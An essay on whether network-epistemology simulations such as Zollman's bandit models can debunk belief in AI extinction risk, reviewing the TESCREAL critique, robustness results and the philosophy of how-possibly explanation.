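# Can network models debunk belief in AI risk? How-possibly explanation and its limits

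## What does the argument from network structure claim?

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication among inquirers affects what they believe. Philosophers and economists write computer simulations of small research communities, and in some of these simulations a closely linked group of honest, rational people settles on a false answer. Critics of the AI industry have separately argued that the fear of an AI catastrophe spread through a handful of overlapping movements that share conferences and funders. According to the argument from network structure, which combines these two ideas, people who worry about AI agree because of who talks to whom, so their agreement should not count as evidence for their view.

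The belief at issue, AI risk belief for short, is that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. A chance is non-negligible if it is too far above zero to ignore, so someone can hold this belief without assigning a specific probability.

Many people who hold the belief do give figures, which vary widely. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's of above 95% for the annihilation of humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who puts extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, at 10% to 20%. Ord and Hubinger are estimating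 different things, since their figures cover different periods.

Another claim is that the risk deserves priority. Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?* quotes the best-known version, a 22-word public statement that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". The probability of extinction alone doesn't determine how high a priority it should be. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% may still put other problems first, perhaps because nobody knows what would reduce it, while someone who thinks the chance is tiny may rank it above everything else by counting all the people who would never be born. The article mocks this second kind of reasoning by applying it to a one-in-a-million chance that aliens land and kill everyone. If the death toll includes trillions of future people, the alien threat starts to rival nuclear war.

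Critics often attack all of these claims at once. But an objection to Yudkowsky's 95% estimate does not refute Ord's 10% estimate, and an objection to the ranking refutes neither estimate.

### What critics say about the belief's origin

The most developed account comes from Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they regard as one bundle. Transhumanism is the project of re-engineering human beings with technology, and Extropianism was its first organised form. Singularitarians look forward to runaway growth in machine intelligence, and cosmists to the colonisation and redesign of space. Rationalism is a movement for better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists hold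 that our actions matter mainly for their effects on the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their paper as claiming that the seven ideologies share a genealogy, that their present-day communities overlap significantly, and that the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) and the fear of apocalypse are two sides of the same coin. Gebru's institute, DAIR, states the thesis more briefly in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle*, objecting that developers of AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability.

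Gebru comes closest to describing a network in a public conversation with Torres, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She says the members of these movements "all go to the same conferences, are in each other's movements", and she calls the result a secular religion. Her main example is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom she had known for years and who did not belong to the bundle. By her account, he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode". She is describing one link and what passed along it. She also mentions that Bengio's brother holds the opposite view, so a second, presumably closer link did not have the same effect.

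Press accounts put the point more bluntly. Salon (2024) names Rationalism and effective altruism as the movements that first developed and promoted the "doomer narrative", and complains that the same people launched the race to build AGI. Fast Company says the story of annihilation was "engineered by two interrelated movements". According to the article, effective altruism had lost its reputation when FTX, its largest funder's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed, and being proved right about AI would restore it. Technology executives liked how powerful the warning made their products seem. Yet the article also grants that most effective altruists are sincerely alarmed. An explanation based on incentives and publicity also has little need for network epistemology, whose simulated inquirers have no reputations to repair and report what they find.

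Almost none of these critics say that AI could not cause extinction. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build well-defined systems with a limited scope. This is advice about research, and whether it is right does not depend on the size of the extinction risk. Fast Company denies that present-day AI threatens the species but allows that a future kind might. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously. They object to the "outsized resources" that longtermism and effective altruism attract and to the false precision of the probabilities.

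Torres's view of AI risk is harder to classify. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* describes a newspaper article in which Torres argued that a superintelligence might well wipe humanity out and that governments should slow or pause AI research if researchers would not. In the 2025 paper, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the doomer position and calls one widely read catastrophe scenario mostly science-fiction speculation. Torres bases neither verdict on the movements' history. Some of the disagreement is also about what "existential risk" means. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres separates the everyday sense of the term, which is human extinction, from a technical sense tied to the TESCREAL ideologies. A reader can reject the technical sense, which counts the loss of a posthuman future, and still worry about everybody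 dying.

Two critics challenge the belief itself, or something near it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tests the chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment against the empirical record of 2023 to 2025. He disputes the claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, which is far stronger than AI risk belief. Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, interview the philosopher David Thorstad, who does not think existential risk is very high. Thorstad traces longtermism to transhumanist roots, much as Gebru and Torres do, and calls this "an important sociological reason why these ideas exist in this community at this time". But he adds that there are also arguments for the ideas, and he contests those on their merits.

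### How a network could produce the agreement

Suppose twenty neighbours buy bread from either an old bakery or a new one. Each chooses the bakery they think is better and tells their friends how the loaf was. An epistemic network is a graph whose points are inquirers, here the neighbours, and whose links show who receives whose evidence or opinions. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals, such as these neighbours, follow simple rules and the researcher watches what the group ends up doing.

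*Scientific Polarization* (2017) sets out the standard version of the model, which goes back to work by Bala and Goyal in 1998. Each agent has a credence, a number between 0 and 1, that action B is better than action A. In an example from *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), an agent with a credence of 0.8 is 80% confident that B is better. In each round, every agent tries the action it thinks is better a fixed number of times and shares the results with its neighbours in the network. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rounds repeat until the whole community agrees or the program reaches its limit.

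All twenty neighbours on the street could wrongly agree that the old bakery is better, even if none of them lied or reasoned badly from what they had heard. This could happen if the new bakery is better but two loaves from its opening week come out burnt. The two buyers tell their friends, and the friends stay with the old bakery. Because nobody buys from the new one, no later loaf can correct the impression.

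Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Tightly connected communities can converge on an error.
2. The AI risk community is tightly connected.
3. So its network explains its agreement.
4. So its agreement is no evidence that the risk is real.
5. So AI risk belief is unjustified, or false.

The word "can" in step 1 matters because a simulation that ends in error shows only that the outcome is possible under its settings. The Zollman effect, in which sparsely linked groups reach the truth more often than fully linked ones, appears in some of these models and under some conditions. The agents in the standard model also try an action many times and see the results, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. Müller and Spielkamp make a related point against those who calculate the risk, arguing that probabilities about AGI are personal judgements on something unprecedented, unlike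 frequencies from coin flips. If that is a reason to distrust the estimates, it is equally a reason to ask whether a model built on repeated trials fits the people who make those estimates.

Step 2 is a factual claim about who receives whose evidence, but the critics have mostly gathered other kinds of facts. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. Two people can meet that definition without ever communicating. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. Shared conferences and funders are better evidence of contact, as is the kind of material in Ahmed and co-authors' study of AI safety's epistemic culture. However, a conference programme does not show who influenced whom. It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Hinton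 and Bengio, for example, worked outside these movements for decades and could be counted as members, converts or independent witnesses.

Step 3 goes from "could have produced" to "did produce", but other histories would leave the same pattern of ties and the same agreement. People who already feared AI may have sought each other out and formed the network as a result. Or the members may have encountered the same arguments and found them good. Torres's own map of the bundle also includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other "accelerationists", who want to build AGI quickly and think doom very unlikely. By Torres's account, they share the doomers' background and much of their vision of the future but disagree about the probability of doom. Membership of the bundle therefore cannot by itself explain why a person comes to fear doom.

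A simple case illustrates step 4. Suppose a newcomer hears twenty neighbours criticise the new bakery, then learns that all twenty opinions trace back to two burnt loaves. This discovery undercuts the belief that the bread is bad, meaning that it removes support for the belief without giving any evidence that the bread is good. If the newcomer instead bought a few loaves and found them excellent, that would rebut the belief, because it would be evidence that the belief is false. An argument from network structure can at most undercut a belief, and it seldom removes all the support. Here the twenty opinions are still worth about two, since two burnt loaves are some evidence about a bakery.

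Step 5 goes further still. Community agreement is only one possible support for belief in AI risk, and a person who has followed the technical arguments or watched AI systems misbehave does not have to rely on it. A critic would have to show that those other supports also fail before calling the belief unjustified, and would need rebutting evidence to call it false, of the kind El Louadi claims to have against the near-certainty of doom.

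### Is this the genetic fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. A belief may be correct even if it began in a science-fiction novel.

A debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification because of how people came to hold it, need not make this mistake. It can leave open whether the belief is true and claim that the process behind it was a poor guide to the truth, because people would have ended up believing much the same thing whether or not it was true. The neighbours' talk was such a process, since two burnt loaves in opening week would have set it off however good the bakery's usual bread was. So a belief's origins can matter to its justification if someone shows that the process was insensitive to the truth in this way. Step 5 commits the fallacy in calling the belief "false" if only the network supports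 that word, and whether "unjustified" also commits it depends on how well the earlier steps hold up.

Gebru, Torres and the journalists argue from intellectual history, money and biography. The modellers take their cases from other subjects. *Scientific Polarization* discusses a dispute over Lyme disease, and *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) cites histories of the phlogiston theory in eighteenth-century chemistry. The five-step argument is a reconstruction from these two literatures, and a limited check found no modelling study that supports the inference joining them at step 3. A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 for a model of AI risk belief gave nine results. Judging by titles and excerpts, none was an agent-based model fitted to the AI risk community. The search covered only one server, so such a model may exist elsewhere.

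## How do network models produce a false consensus, and how often?

Step 1 of the argument, that tightly connected communities can converge on an error, rests largely on one family of simulations, based on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used that model to study how small groups of scientists would fare under different patterns of communication. The results are known as the Zollman effect.

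Bala and Goyal use a bandit model, in which agents repeatedly choose between options of uncertain success and learn only about the option they try. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

### How the agents learn

Suppose doctors have an established treatment, A, and a new one, B. Everyone knows that A succeeds with probability 0.5. B succeeds with probability either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. Everyone knows the size of e, but nobody knows whether B is better or worse than A.

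In each round, as described earlier, agents try the option they favour n times, share the results with their neighbours, and update their credences. An agent favours B when her credence that B is better is above 0.5.

Suppose an agent learns of n trials of B, of which k succeeded. If B is the better option, the probability of that particular run of results is (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is the worse option, the two exponents change places. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the agent should multiply the odds that B is better:

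((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The odds are the credence divided by one minus the credence, so a credence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. The exponent, 2k − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures. The update depends only on this margin, so 6 successes in 10 trials change an agent's odds by the same factor as 51 in 100. Trials of A don't change anyone's credence, because A succeeds half the time whether B is good or bad.

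Suppose e is 0.1 and B really is better, so it succeeds 60% of the time. Ruth, Omar and Jill all lean towards B, and each tries it ten times.

| Agent | Credence in B at the start | Successes in 10 trials | New credence if working alone | New credence if all three share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.55 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Omar | 0.60 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Jill | 0.65 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Together they have 14 successes and 16 failures. The margin is −2, so everyone's odds are multiplied by 1.5^(−2), or about 0.44, and all three credences fall below 0.5. From the next round on, all three use A. Nobody reports another result for B, so the credences stay where they are and the group never returns to the better treatment.

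Nobody has reasoned badly, since 14 successes in 30 trials are evidence against B. But if the three had worked separately, only Ruth would have given up on B, and Omar's and Jill's later trials would probably have shown that it was better.

If the three agents share all their results, testing stops after one round whenever 14 or fewer of the 30 trials succeed, which happens about 10% of the time. If they work alone, testing stops after one round only when every agent gets four or fewer successes. The chance of that is about 17% for any one agent and about 0.5% for all three.

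Complete isolation doesn't solve the problem, though, because an isolated agent who gives up on B never learns that it kept working for someone else. The networks that do best in Zollman's simulations have few links but still connect everyone. If Ruth had one link to Omar, she might return to B after seeing his later results.

Zollman's example involves four medical researchers. Two of them test a new treatment that is better than the old one, and both get slightly discouraging results. The chance of this is 16% on his numbers. After they all meet and share the results, even the most optimistic researcher has a credence of only 0.46 that the new treatment is better. If she had seen only her own data, she would have stayed at 0.56 and run another experiment.

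### Which mistakes last

In this model a group can permanently give up on a good option, but it can hardly ever settle on a bad one. Suppose B is worse than A. Anyone who favours B will try it, and in the long run the failures will outnumber the successes and lower their credence in B until the last supporter gives up.

Zollman briefly confirms this. B is the better option in all his main simulations, but he says that when A is better, convergence is "guaranteed" and the network affects only how long it takes.

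The rule for ending a run creates a small exception. The program stops when every agent uses A, or when every agent's credence in B is above 0.9999. A long lucky streak could push credence in a bad option past that threshold before failures brought it back down. By a standard result in probability theory, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 10,000 for an agent who starts with a credence of 0.5.

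The asymmetry depends partly on the assumption that everyone knows how good A is. Zollman admits that this assumption is not innocuous, but reports that a model without it gave similar results. In his 2010 version, agents are uncertain about both options. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains that each agent's belief is a beta distribution, a curve that spreads the agent's confidence over every possible success rate from 0 to 1. A group can then get stuck on either the new option or the old one. It will still have a fair idea of how well the option it settles on works, because it keeps trying it, but it will be wrong about the option it has stopped trying.

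This makes the model awkward for critics of AI risk belief, who need an example of a false alarm that lasts. To apply the model, they would have to say what the worried community has stopped testing. They could say that B stands for developing advanced AI and A for holding back. The false consensus would then be a group that is frightened by a few bad early results, stops building, and never learns that the technology was safe. That could describe a community that had stopped, but companies are still building and testing AI systems, and some of the people doing this work hold AI risk belief themselves, as Hubinger does at Anthropic.

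B could equally stand for research into AI catastrophe and A for ordinary computer science. The model would then describe how researchers might wrongly dismiss the risk after looking at it briefly, finding the first results unpromising and moving on. The mathematics fits both readings equally well. In both, the error lasts only because people have stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

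### How often groups go wrong

Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a ring, which he calls a cycle, each agent hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one agent is also linked to everyone else, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. He drew the starting credences at random between 0 and 1 and ran each combination of network and group size 10,000 times. The ring did best and the complete network did worst.

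The size of the gap between complete networks and rings depends on the settings. In a replication with ten agents, a success rate of 0.501 for B and 1,000 trials per agent per round, about 11% of complete networks gave up on the better option, compared with about 3% of rings.

Some of these errors come from the agents' starting credences, not from communication. When these credences are random, each agent has an even chance of starting below 0.5. If all of them do, nobody ever tries B. The chance of this is one in eight for a group of three, whatever its network, but only about one in a thousand for a group of ten.

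Zollman also examined every possible network of up to six agents. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks did worse. Clustering, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, improved the prediction a little. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference.

The last result is surprising because Bala and Goyal had drawn attention to highly connected individuals. They proved that, under mild assumptions, an infinite line of agents who each watch their two neighbors always finds the better option. When they added a "royal family" whom everybody watches, error became possible, because the family's bad luck affects the whole population. Zollman's wheel is a small version of this arrangement, yet it outperforms the complete network, where everyone is equally connected. He therefore concludes that the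 harm comes from the number of links. For the argument about AI, this means that identifying one influential figure, as Gebru does with Tegmark, does little to show whether the whole network is of the risky kind.

He traces the harm to two effects, both visible when he compares complete networks of six agents with the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing round for B, about four times as many agents change their minds in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent is still testing B, the complete network is almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. Sharing all results keeps credences closer to 0.5, where one more bad result is enough to push them below it.

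### What an outsider can infer

Suppose someone thinks B is equally likely to be better or worse than A, and then learns only that ten agents have agreed on A. Suppose also that groups always abandon B when it is worse, as they do in Zollman's model.

In 100 of 200 fully linked groups, B is worse than A, and all 100 groups correctly agree on A. In the other 100, B is better, and 11 groups agree on A by mistake. So 11 of the 111 agreements on A are wrong, or about 10%. For rings, the figure is 3 out of 103, or about 3%.

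If the outsider thought the group was a ring and then learns that it is fully linked, her confidence in its verdict should fall from 97% to 90%. That is still far above the 50% she started with. If the group had agreed on B, she could be almost certain that it was right.

Her initial confidence matters too. If she had started out 80% confident that B was better, she should put the chance of a mistaken agreement on A at about 31% for a fully linked group and 11% for a ring. A community's density therefore gives stronger grounds for doubt to a critic who already has good reasons to reject its view than to a neutral observer. But most of the critic's doubt then comes from those other reasons.

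If a fully linked group makes an error, density is probably to blame, but most fully linked groups don't make one. Take 100 fully linked groups and 100 rings, all in cases where B is better. The fully linked groups make 11 errors and the rings make 3, so density accounts for roughly 8 of the 11.

But 89 of the 100 fully linked groups got the right answer. Someone who uses the network to debunk belief in AI risk wants to infer an error from its density. The relevant figure is the 11% of fully linked groups that didn't get the right answer, and even that comes from settings chosen to make the effect visible.

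### Where the effect disappears

Robustness analysis means checking whether a model's result holds when its parameters and assumptions change. Zollman claimed in a footnote that the ranking of the three networks stays the same for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by simulating rings and complete networks under a much wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 runs for each. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of agents from 4 to 100, and the number of trials each agent ran per round.

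With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points once B succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, the simulations showed no difference.

This is because chance can easily hide a tiny difference but is much less likely to hide a larger one. At a success rate of 0.501, an agent can expect 501 successes in 1,000 trials, but luck typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so about 46% of batches contain more failures than successes and count against B. At 0.525, the agent can expect 525 successes and only about 5% of batches count against B, so the fully linked group has few misleading results to spread.

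Larger groups are also safer, because they pool more data in each round. At 0.501, the setting that Zollman used, complete networks of 100 agents found the better option in 99.12% of runs, and rings of the same size found it in 100%. The complete networks needed 20 rounds on average, while the rings needed 1,977.

The ring's advantage also grows when agents run fewer trials per round, because they update more often on short, unrepresentative runs of results. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only where learning is difficult, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small and the batches are small. They never saw the complete network do better in this model, so the ring may still have an advantage too slight to detect under other conditions.

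It is unclear whether AI risk counts as a difficult question in this sense. A critic could fairly say that the evidence is thin and ambiguous, which is where the Zollman effect appears, but difficulty here depends on a success rate, a batch size and a number of agents. None of these has an obvious counterpart in a dispute about something that has never happened. Even for ordinary sciences, Rosenstock and colleagues say they don't know which communities resemble which model settings. They think their results should make people somewhat less worried about the effect in real life.

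They also point out that it would be odd to advise scientists to share less, since they would then look at less data exactly when data are scarce. A group could get the same protection by demanding more evidence before it gives up on an option, or by having stubborn members who keep testing it.

Wu and O'Connor (2021) compare several ways of temporarily preserving a variety of approaches, and stress that a community also does harm when it is slow to agree on a theory that works. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that groups reach a correct consensus later when their members discount good evidence. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare the effects of density, community size, the strength of people's prior beliefs, adaptive learning and weak ties. They conclude that cutting links is only one way to stop a group from settling too early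 on a bad theory.

### What happens when the agents behave differently

Zollman's agents always do what currently looks best. The harm from dense links depends heavily on this habit, as later models show.

In Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman's 2016 model, agents usually choose the option with the best record so far but occasionally try the other. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with groups of eight. When agents explored 5% of the time, those in rings earned more than those in complete networks. When they explored 35% of the time, those in complete networks earned more. Exploration keeps producing new evidence about the unpopular option, and dense links spread that evidence to everyone. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

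The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes, however, that if each scientist explores only as much as suits her own interests, she will leave the exploring to others, and the group will explore too little. So we can't assume that a real community contains enough explorers.

Hesitating before dropping a theory also helps. The same encyclopedia describes a 2020 model by Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja in which scientists do this, and a fully linked community keeps enough variety to outperform more sparsely linked ones. In our example, Jill ended on a credence of 0.45. If she had run one more batch before giving up, the group would have had another chance to discover that B was better.

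Other models replace the slot machines. AnneMarie Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Christian Straßer represent rival research programmes as trees of arguments, which agents explore branch by branch. An argument in one tree can attack an argument in another. An agent may therefore accept a bad argument because she hasn't yet found the objection to it, or reject a good one because she hasn't found the reply to an objection. This model is closer to the debate over AI risk, much of which concerns arguments and objections. It also allows a group to accept something false, which Zollman's 2007 model practically rules out.

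According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this model also shows one way a highly connected group can keep rival theories alive. In one version, all the scientists are deceptive, reporting findings that favour their own theory and hiding its problems. Such groups do worse than honest ones, but adding links makes them more likely to find the best theory.

More links also help in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which an industry pays some participants to promote its product whatever the evidence shows. The honest agents can protect themselves by communicating more with each other or by learning whom to ignore. Critics of AI risk belief often mention funders and companies that stand to gain from it. If those interests are the problem, the model gives some reason to think that a well-connected community would resist them better than a sparsely connected one.

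*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* gives another example of dense links speeding up a correction. Its agents choose between the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a substance, and the oxygen theory. For 80 rounds, all 24 agents receive evidence that fits phlogiston. The evidence then changes to favour oxygen, but only four agents see the change clearly, while the other twenty see faint traces of it. Among these twenty, support for oxygen spread faster in a complete network, and in a wheel with a well-informed agent at the hub, than when the two groups formed separate clusters with a few bridges between them. In a ring, support was still rising when the simulation ended after 600 rounds.

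This doesn't refute Zollman, because the agents never choose which experiments to run. Evidence keeps arriving whatever they believe, so abandoning a theory doesn't stop them from learning more about it. The paper suggests letting agents choose their experiments as a next step. But its current set-up may better represent people who follow AI news without running their own tests, since what they read doesn't depend only on which view they favour.

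### Sharing verdicts instead of data

Agents in the bandit models share their results, whereas people who talk about AI risk often share a conclusion, such as "I think the danger is real" or a probability of doom. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad 2025) shows how much this difference can matter.

Assaad simulated groups of ten agents who try to find out whether a hypothesis is true. In each round, every agent receives one piece of evidence, which points the right way between 51% and 90% of the time, depending on the settings. The simulation then splits into four parallel versions, in which agents keep their evidence to themselves, share it, average their credences with those of their neighbours, or just announce "yes" or "no". Each version runs for 100 rounds.

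When agents interpreted the evidence correctly, groups that shared it were the most accurate, followed by groups that used averaging and then groups that didn't communicate. Groups that exchanged only yes-or-no verdicts were the least accurate, and only they reached a false consensus.

A false consensus can form because Assaad's agents treat a neighbour's verdict as new evidence, and count it again every round. Suppose the evidence is right 60% of the time, and an agent has eight neighbours who all say "no". Each "no" divides her odds on the hypothesis by 1.5. Even if her own test favours the hypothesis, her odds fall by a factor of about 17 in that round. A few misleading results at the start can therefore set off a run of "no" verdicts that later evidence can't reverse. This is a form of information cascade, which a later section discusses.

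In this model, the evidence is symmetrical and agents receive it whatever they believe, so a group could just as easily talk itself into a false hypothesis as out of a true one. Of the models in this section, this one fits the critics' complaint best, but it also fits a circle of sceptics who reassure each other that the danger is science fiction.

But the result depends on agents who count the same opinion as new evidence each time they hear it. A reasonable person wouldn't count a friend's opinion twice because the friend repeated it. Assaad says that the runaway effect is especially likely in well-connected networks, but the published results average over networks of different density, so they don't show how much density contributes. The agents also can't explain their reasons, and Assaad takes the poor results partly as a sign that bare yes-or-no reports are too crude a model of scientific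 communication.

Sharing conclusions can also help. In the combustion model, the twenty badly informed agents accepted the oxygen theory within the simulated period only when other agents told them how strongly they supported each theory. Hearing what each theory predicted was not enough. Agents in this model shared their degrees of support and combined them with their own, whereas Assaad's agents could only say yes or no.

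Assaad also biased some agents to read too much or too little into the evidence. Sharing weak evidence now led to worse results than not communicating, because agents who undervalued it went wrong faster when they had more of it. Averaging worked best, since the biases tended to cancel out. So even within one simulation, whether communication helps depends on what agents pass on and how they interpret it.

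### Experiments with people

A few researchers have put human volunteers into artificial networks, with mixed results. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments that found some evidence for an effect like Zollman's, one by Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone (2008) and one by Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson (2015). In the 2008 experiment, participants searched a space for the areas with the highest payoff. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult, which matches the simulations.

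Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) also found an advantage for partial connection. In their computer game, members of fully connected groups copied the most successful players, so their solutions became less varied. Partially connected groups kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a complex problem. Networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones, although earlier work had suggested that slow networks would do better on this kind of problem. One reason was that the network influenced how much people chose to explore, whereas in most simulations the programmer fixes the rule for exploring in advance.

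The search tasks also differ from the situation in Zollman's 2007 model. Participants looked for the best of many possible solutions, and the researchers scored the solutions they found. The researchers did not measure whether a group had settled on a false answer to a yes-or-no question, which a critic of AI risk belief would need to know.

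## What does a how-possibly explanation establish?

A critic of AI risk belief can use network models to describe several ways a community could have gone wrong. Step 3 of the argument makes the stronger claim that the network did produce the agreement. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about what we learn from an account of how something could have happened, and the answer affects how much of the argument a simulation can support.

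### From Dray's question to Verreault-Julien's formula

A family leaves the dog in the garden, shuts the doors and goes out. They come home to find it asleep on the sofa, and nobody can understand how it got in. Then someone notices that the kitchen window is open. The family now knows how the dog could have got in, but not why it came inside.

The philosopher William Dray drew attention to how-possibly explanations in a 1957 book on history. People ask for them when they wonder how something could have happened, rather than why it did. Dray thought a satisfactory answer often names only one or a few necessary conditions, such as a way into the house. We can accept such an answer without knowing what would have been sufficient for the event.

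He was arguing against the covering-law theory of explanation, which Carl Hempel had made famous. On that theory, we explain an event by showing that general laws and the circumstances gave us reason to expect it. An open window alone is not a reason to expect a dog on the sofa, so by Hempel's standard the family's explanation is incomplete. Pearson disagrees that how-possibly explanations are incomplete, but describes this as the commonly accepted view. David Resnik, for instance, held in 1991 that how-possibly explanations in biology are inherently incomplete but useful, because they set an agenda for research. The family, for example, could look for muddy paw prints on the windowsill.

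In 2010, Patrick Forber tried to recover Dray's position that how-possibly explanations can be complete. Thomas Reydon replied in a comment with a title describing them as both genuine explanations and helpful heuristics, and Forber responded in *Conjecture and explanation* (2012). They disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation is a stage on the way to an actual one or a distinct kind of explanation. On the first view, paw prints would turn "the dog could have come through the window" into "the dog came through the window". On the second, the open window is already the answer to the family's question, and the paw prints are the answer to a different one.

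On either view, the family can't conclude from the open window that the dog came in through it, because a neighbour with a key may have let the dog in. Likewise, if a simulation shows one way that belief in AI risk could arise, a critic can't conclude that it actually arose that way.

People also use the term in different ways. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* separates accounts that remove an apparent impossibility, as the open window does, from accounts that offer one potential explanation, usually with others to follow. The network account of AI risk belief is mostly the second kind, because few people are puzzled that those who attend the same conferences agree with each other. The network is one of several candidate explanations for their agreement.

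*How to Explain How-Possibly* adds that showing that something is possible differs from explaining how it is possible. Seeing the dog on the sofa shows that it could get in, but doesn't explain how. A simulation can do both for its own artificial community. A run that ends in error shows that the error can occur, and tracing the unlucky results from agent to agent explains how.

In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, Verreault-Julien (2018) gives how-actually explanations the form "p because q", given some initial conditions c. How-possibly explanations have the form "it is possible that: p because q", given c. Models are evidence for claims of either form.

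The how-actually claim is that the AI risk community agrees because its members are closely linked. The how-possibly claim is only that this might be the reason. A critic can't get from the possible claim to the actual one just by showing that the community agrees and that its members are closely linked, because they might still agree for some other reason. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues similarly that a simple model may accurately represent both the thing to be explained and the thing that is supposed to explain it, and still offer only a possible explanation.

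"Possible" may also mean only that we can't rule something out. Verreault-Julien (2023) discusses a paradox that results from this in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*. The less we know, the less we can rule out, so ignorance seems to make how-possibly explanations more valuable. Someone who knows nothing about the AI risk community can't rule out that its agreement came from its network, from good arguments, or from a shared interest in science fiction.

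Philosophers still disagree about whether how-possibly explanations improve our understanding. *Understanding and how-possibly explanations* (2025) argues that the two sides are closer than they appear, partly because a how-possibly explanation can be correct. For example, it can be true that the network could have produced the agreement, even if it didn't.

### Šešelja's three grades

*What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* (Šešelja 2022) sorts explanations by what we know about the conditions c. In a model of a research community, these conditions include its size, how its members communicate, and how they decide which theory to pursue.

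| Grade | What we know about the conditions | What it would claim about AI risk belief |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemically opaque how-possibly | We may not know which conditions are needed, or whether they hold in the case | Close links could lead some community to a false consensus, under conditions nobody has specified |
| Causal how-possibly | We know which conditions are needed, but they may not hold in the case | Close links could do this in a community that meets the listed conditions, which this one may or may not do |
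| How-actually | We know which conditions are needed and that they hold in the case | This community agrees because of its close links |

In the lecture *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, Šešelja (2026) says that some models of cities provide how-actually explanations, such as why a particular transport investment changed a city the way it did. If a model provides a how-actually explanation of the spread of influenza, it provides a causal how-possibly explanation when researchers use it to study the spread of COVID-19. She classes virtually all highly idealised models as opaque if nobody has evaluated them against a specific real case.

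Zollman's result is initially opaque because it doesn't specify when to expect a closely linked community to give up on the better hypothesis. In her 2022 paper, Šešelja uses later work to add three conditions that turn the result into a causal how-possibly explanation.

The inquiry must be difficult, a condition that comes mainly from parameter checks by Rosenstock and colleagues. They found the effect only when the options were hard to tell apart or data were scarce.

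There must also be no other source of diversity. In Zollman's 2010 model, agents who started with extreme beliefs kept working on their own hypotheses when the early results were misleading, and the complete network then did better than the ring. This reversal depends on when the simulation stops, because such agents reach the better hypothesis in every network if given enough time. Scientists who wait before they abandon a theory also preserve diversity.

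Finally, researchers working on one hypothesis must learn nothing about its rivals. This holds for slot machines, since pulling one lever gives no information about another. It often fails in science, where a researcher may find an anomaly that a rival theory can explain but her own cannot. In simulations that allow for this, close links between researchers tend to help.

Šešelja leaves the list open by adding "potentially some additional assumptions". She also warns against relying too much on robustness analysis. A result may hold under every change researchers have tried and still depend on an assumption they haven't tested. Or the real community may correspond to very specific settings that nobody has examined carefully.

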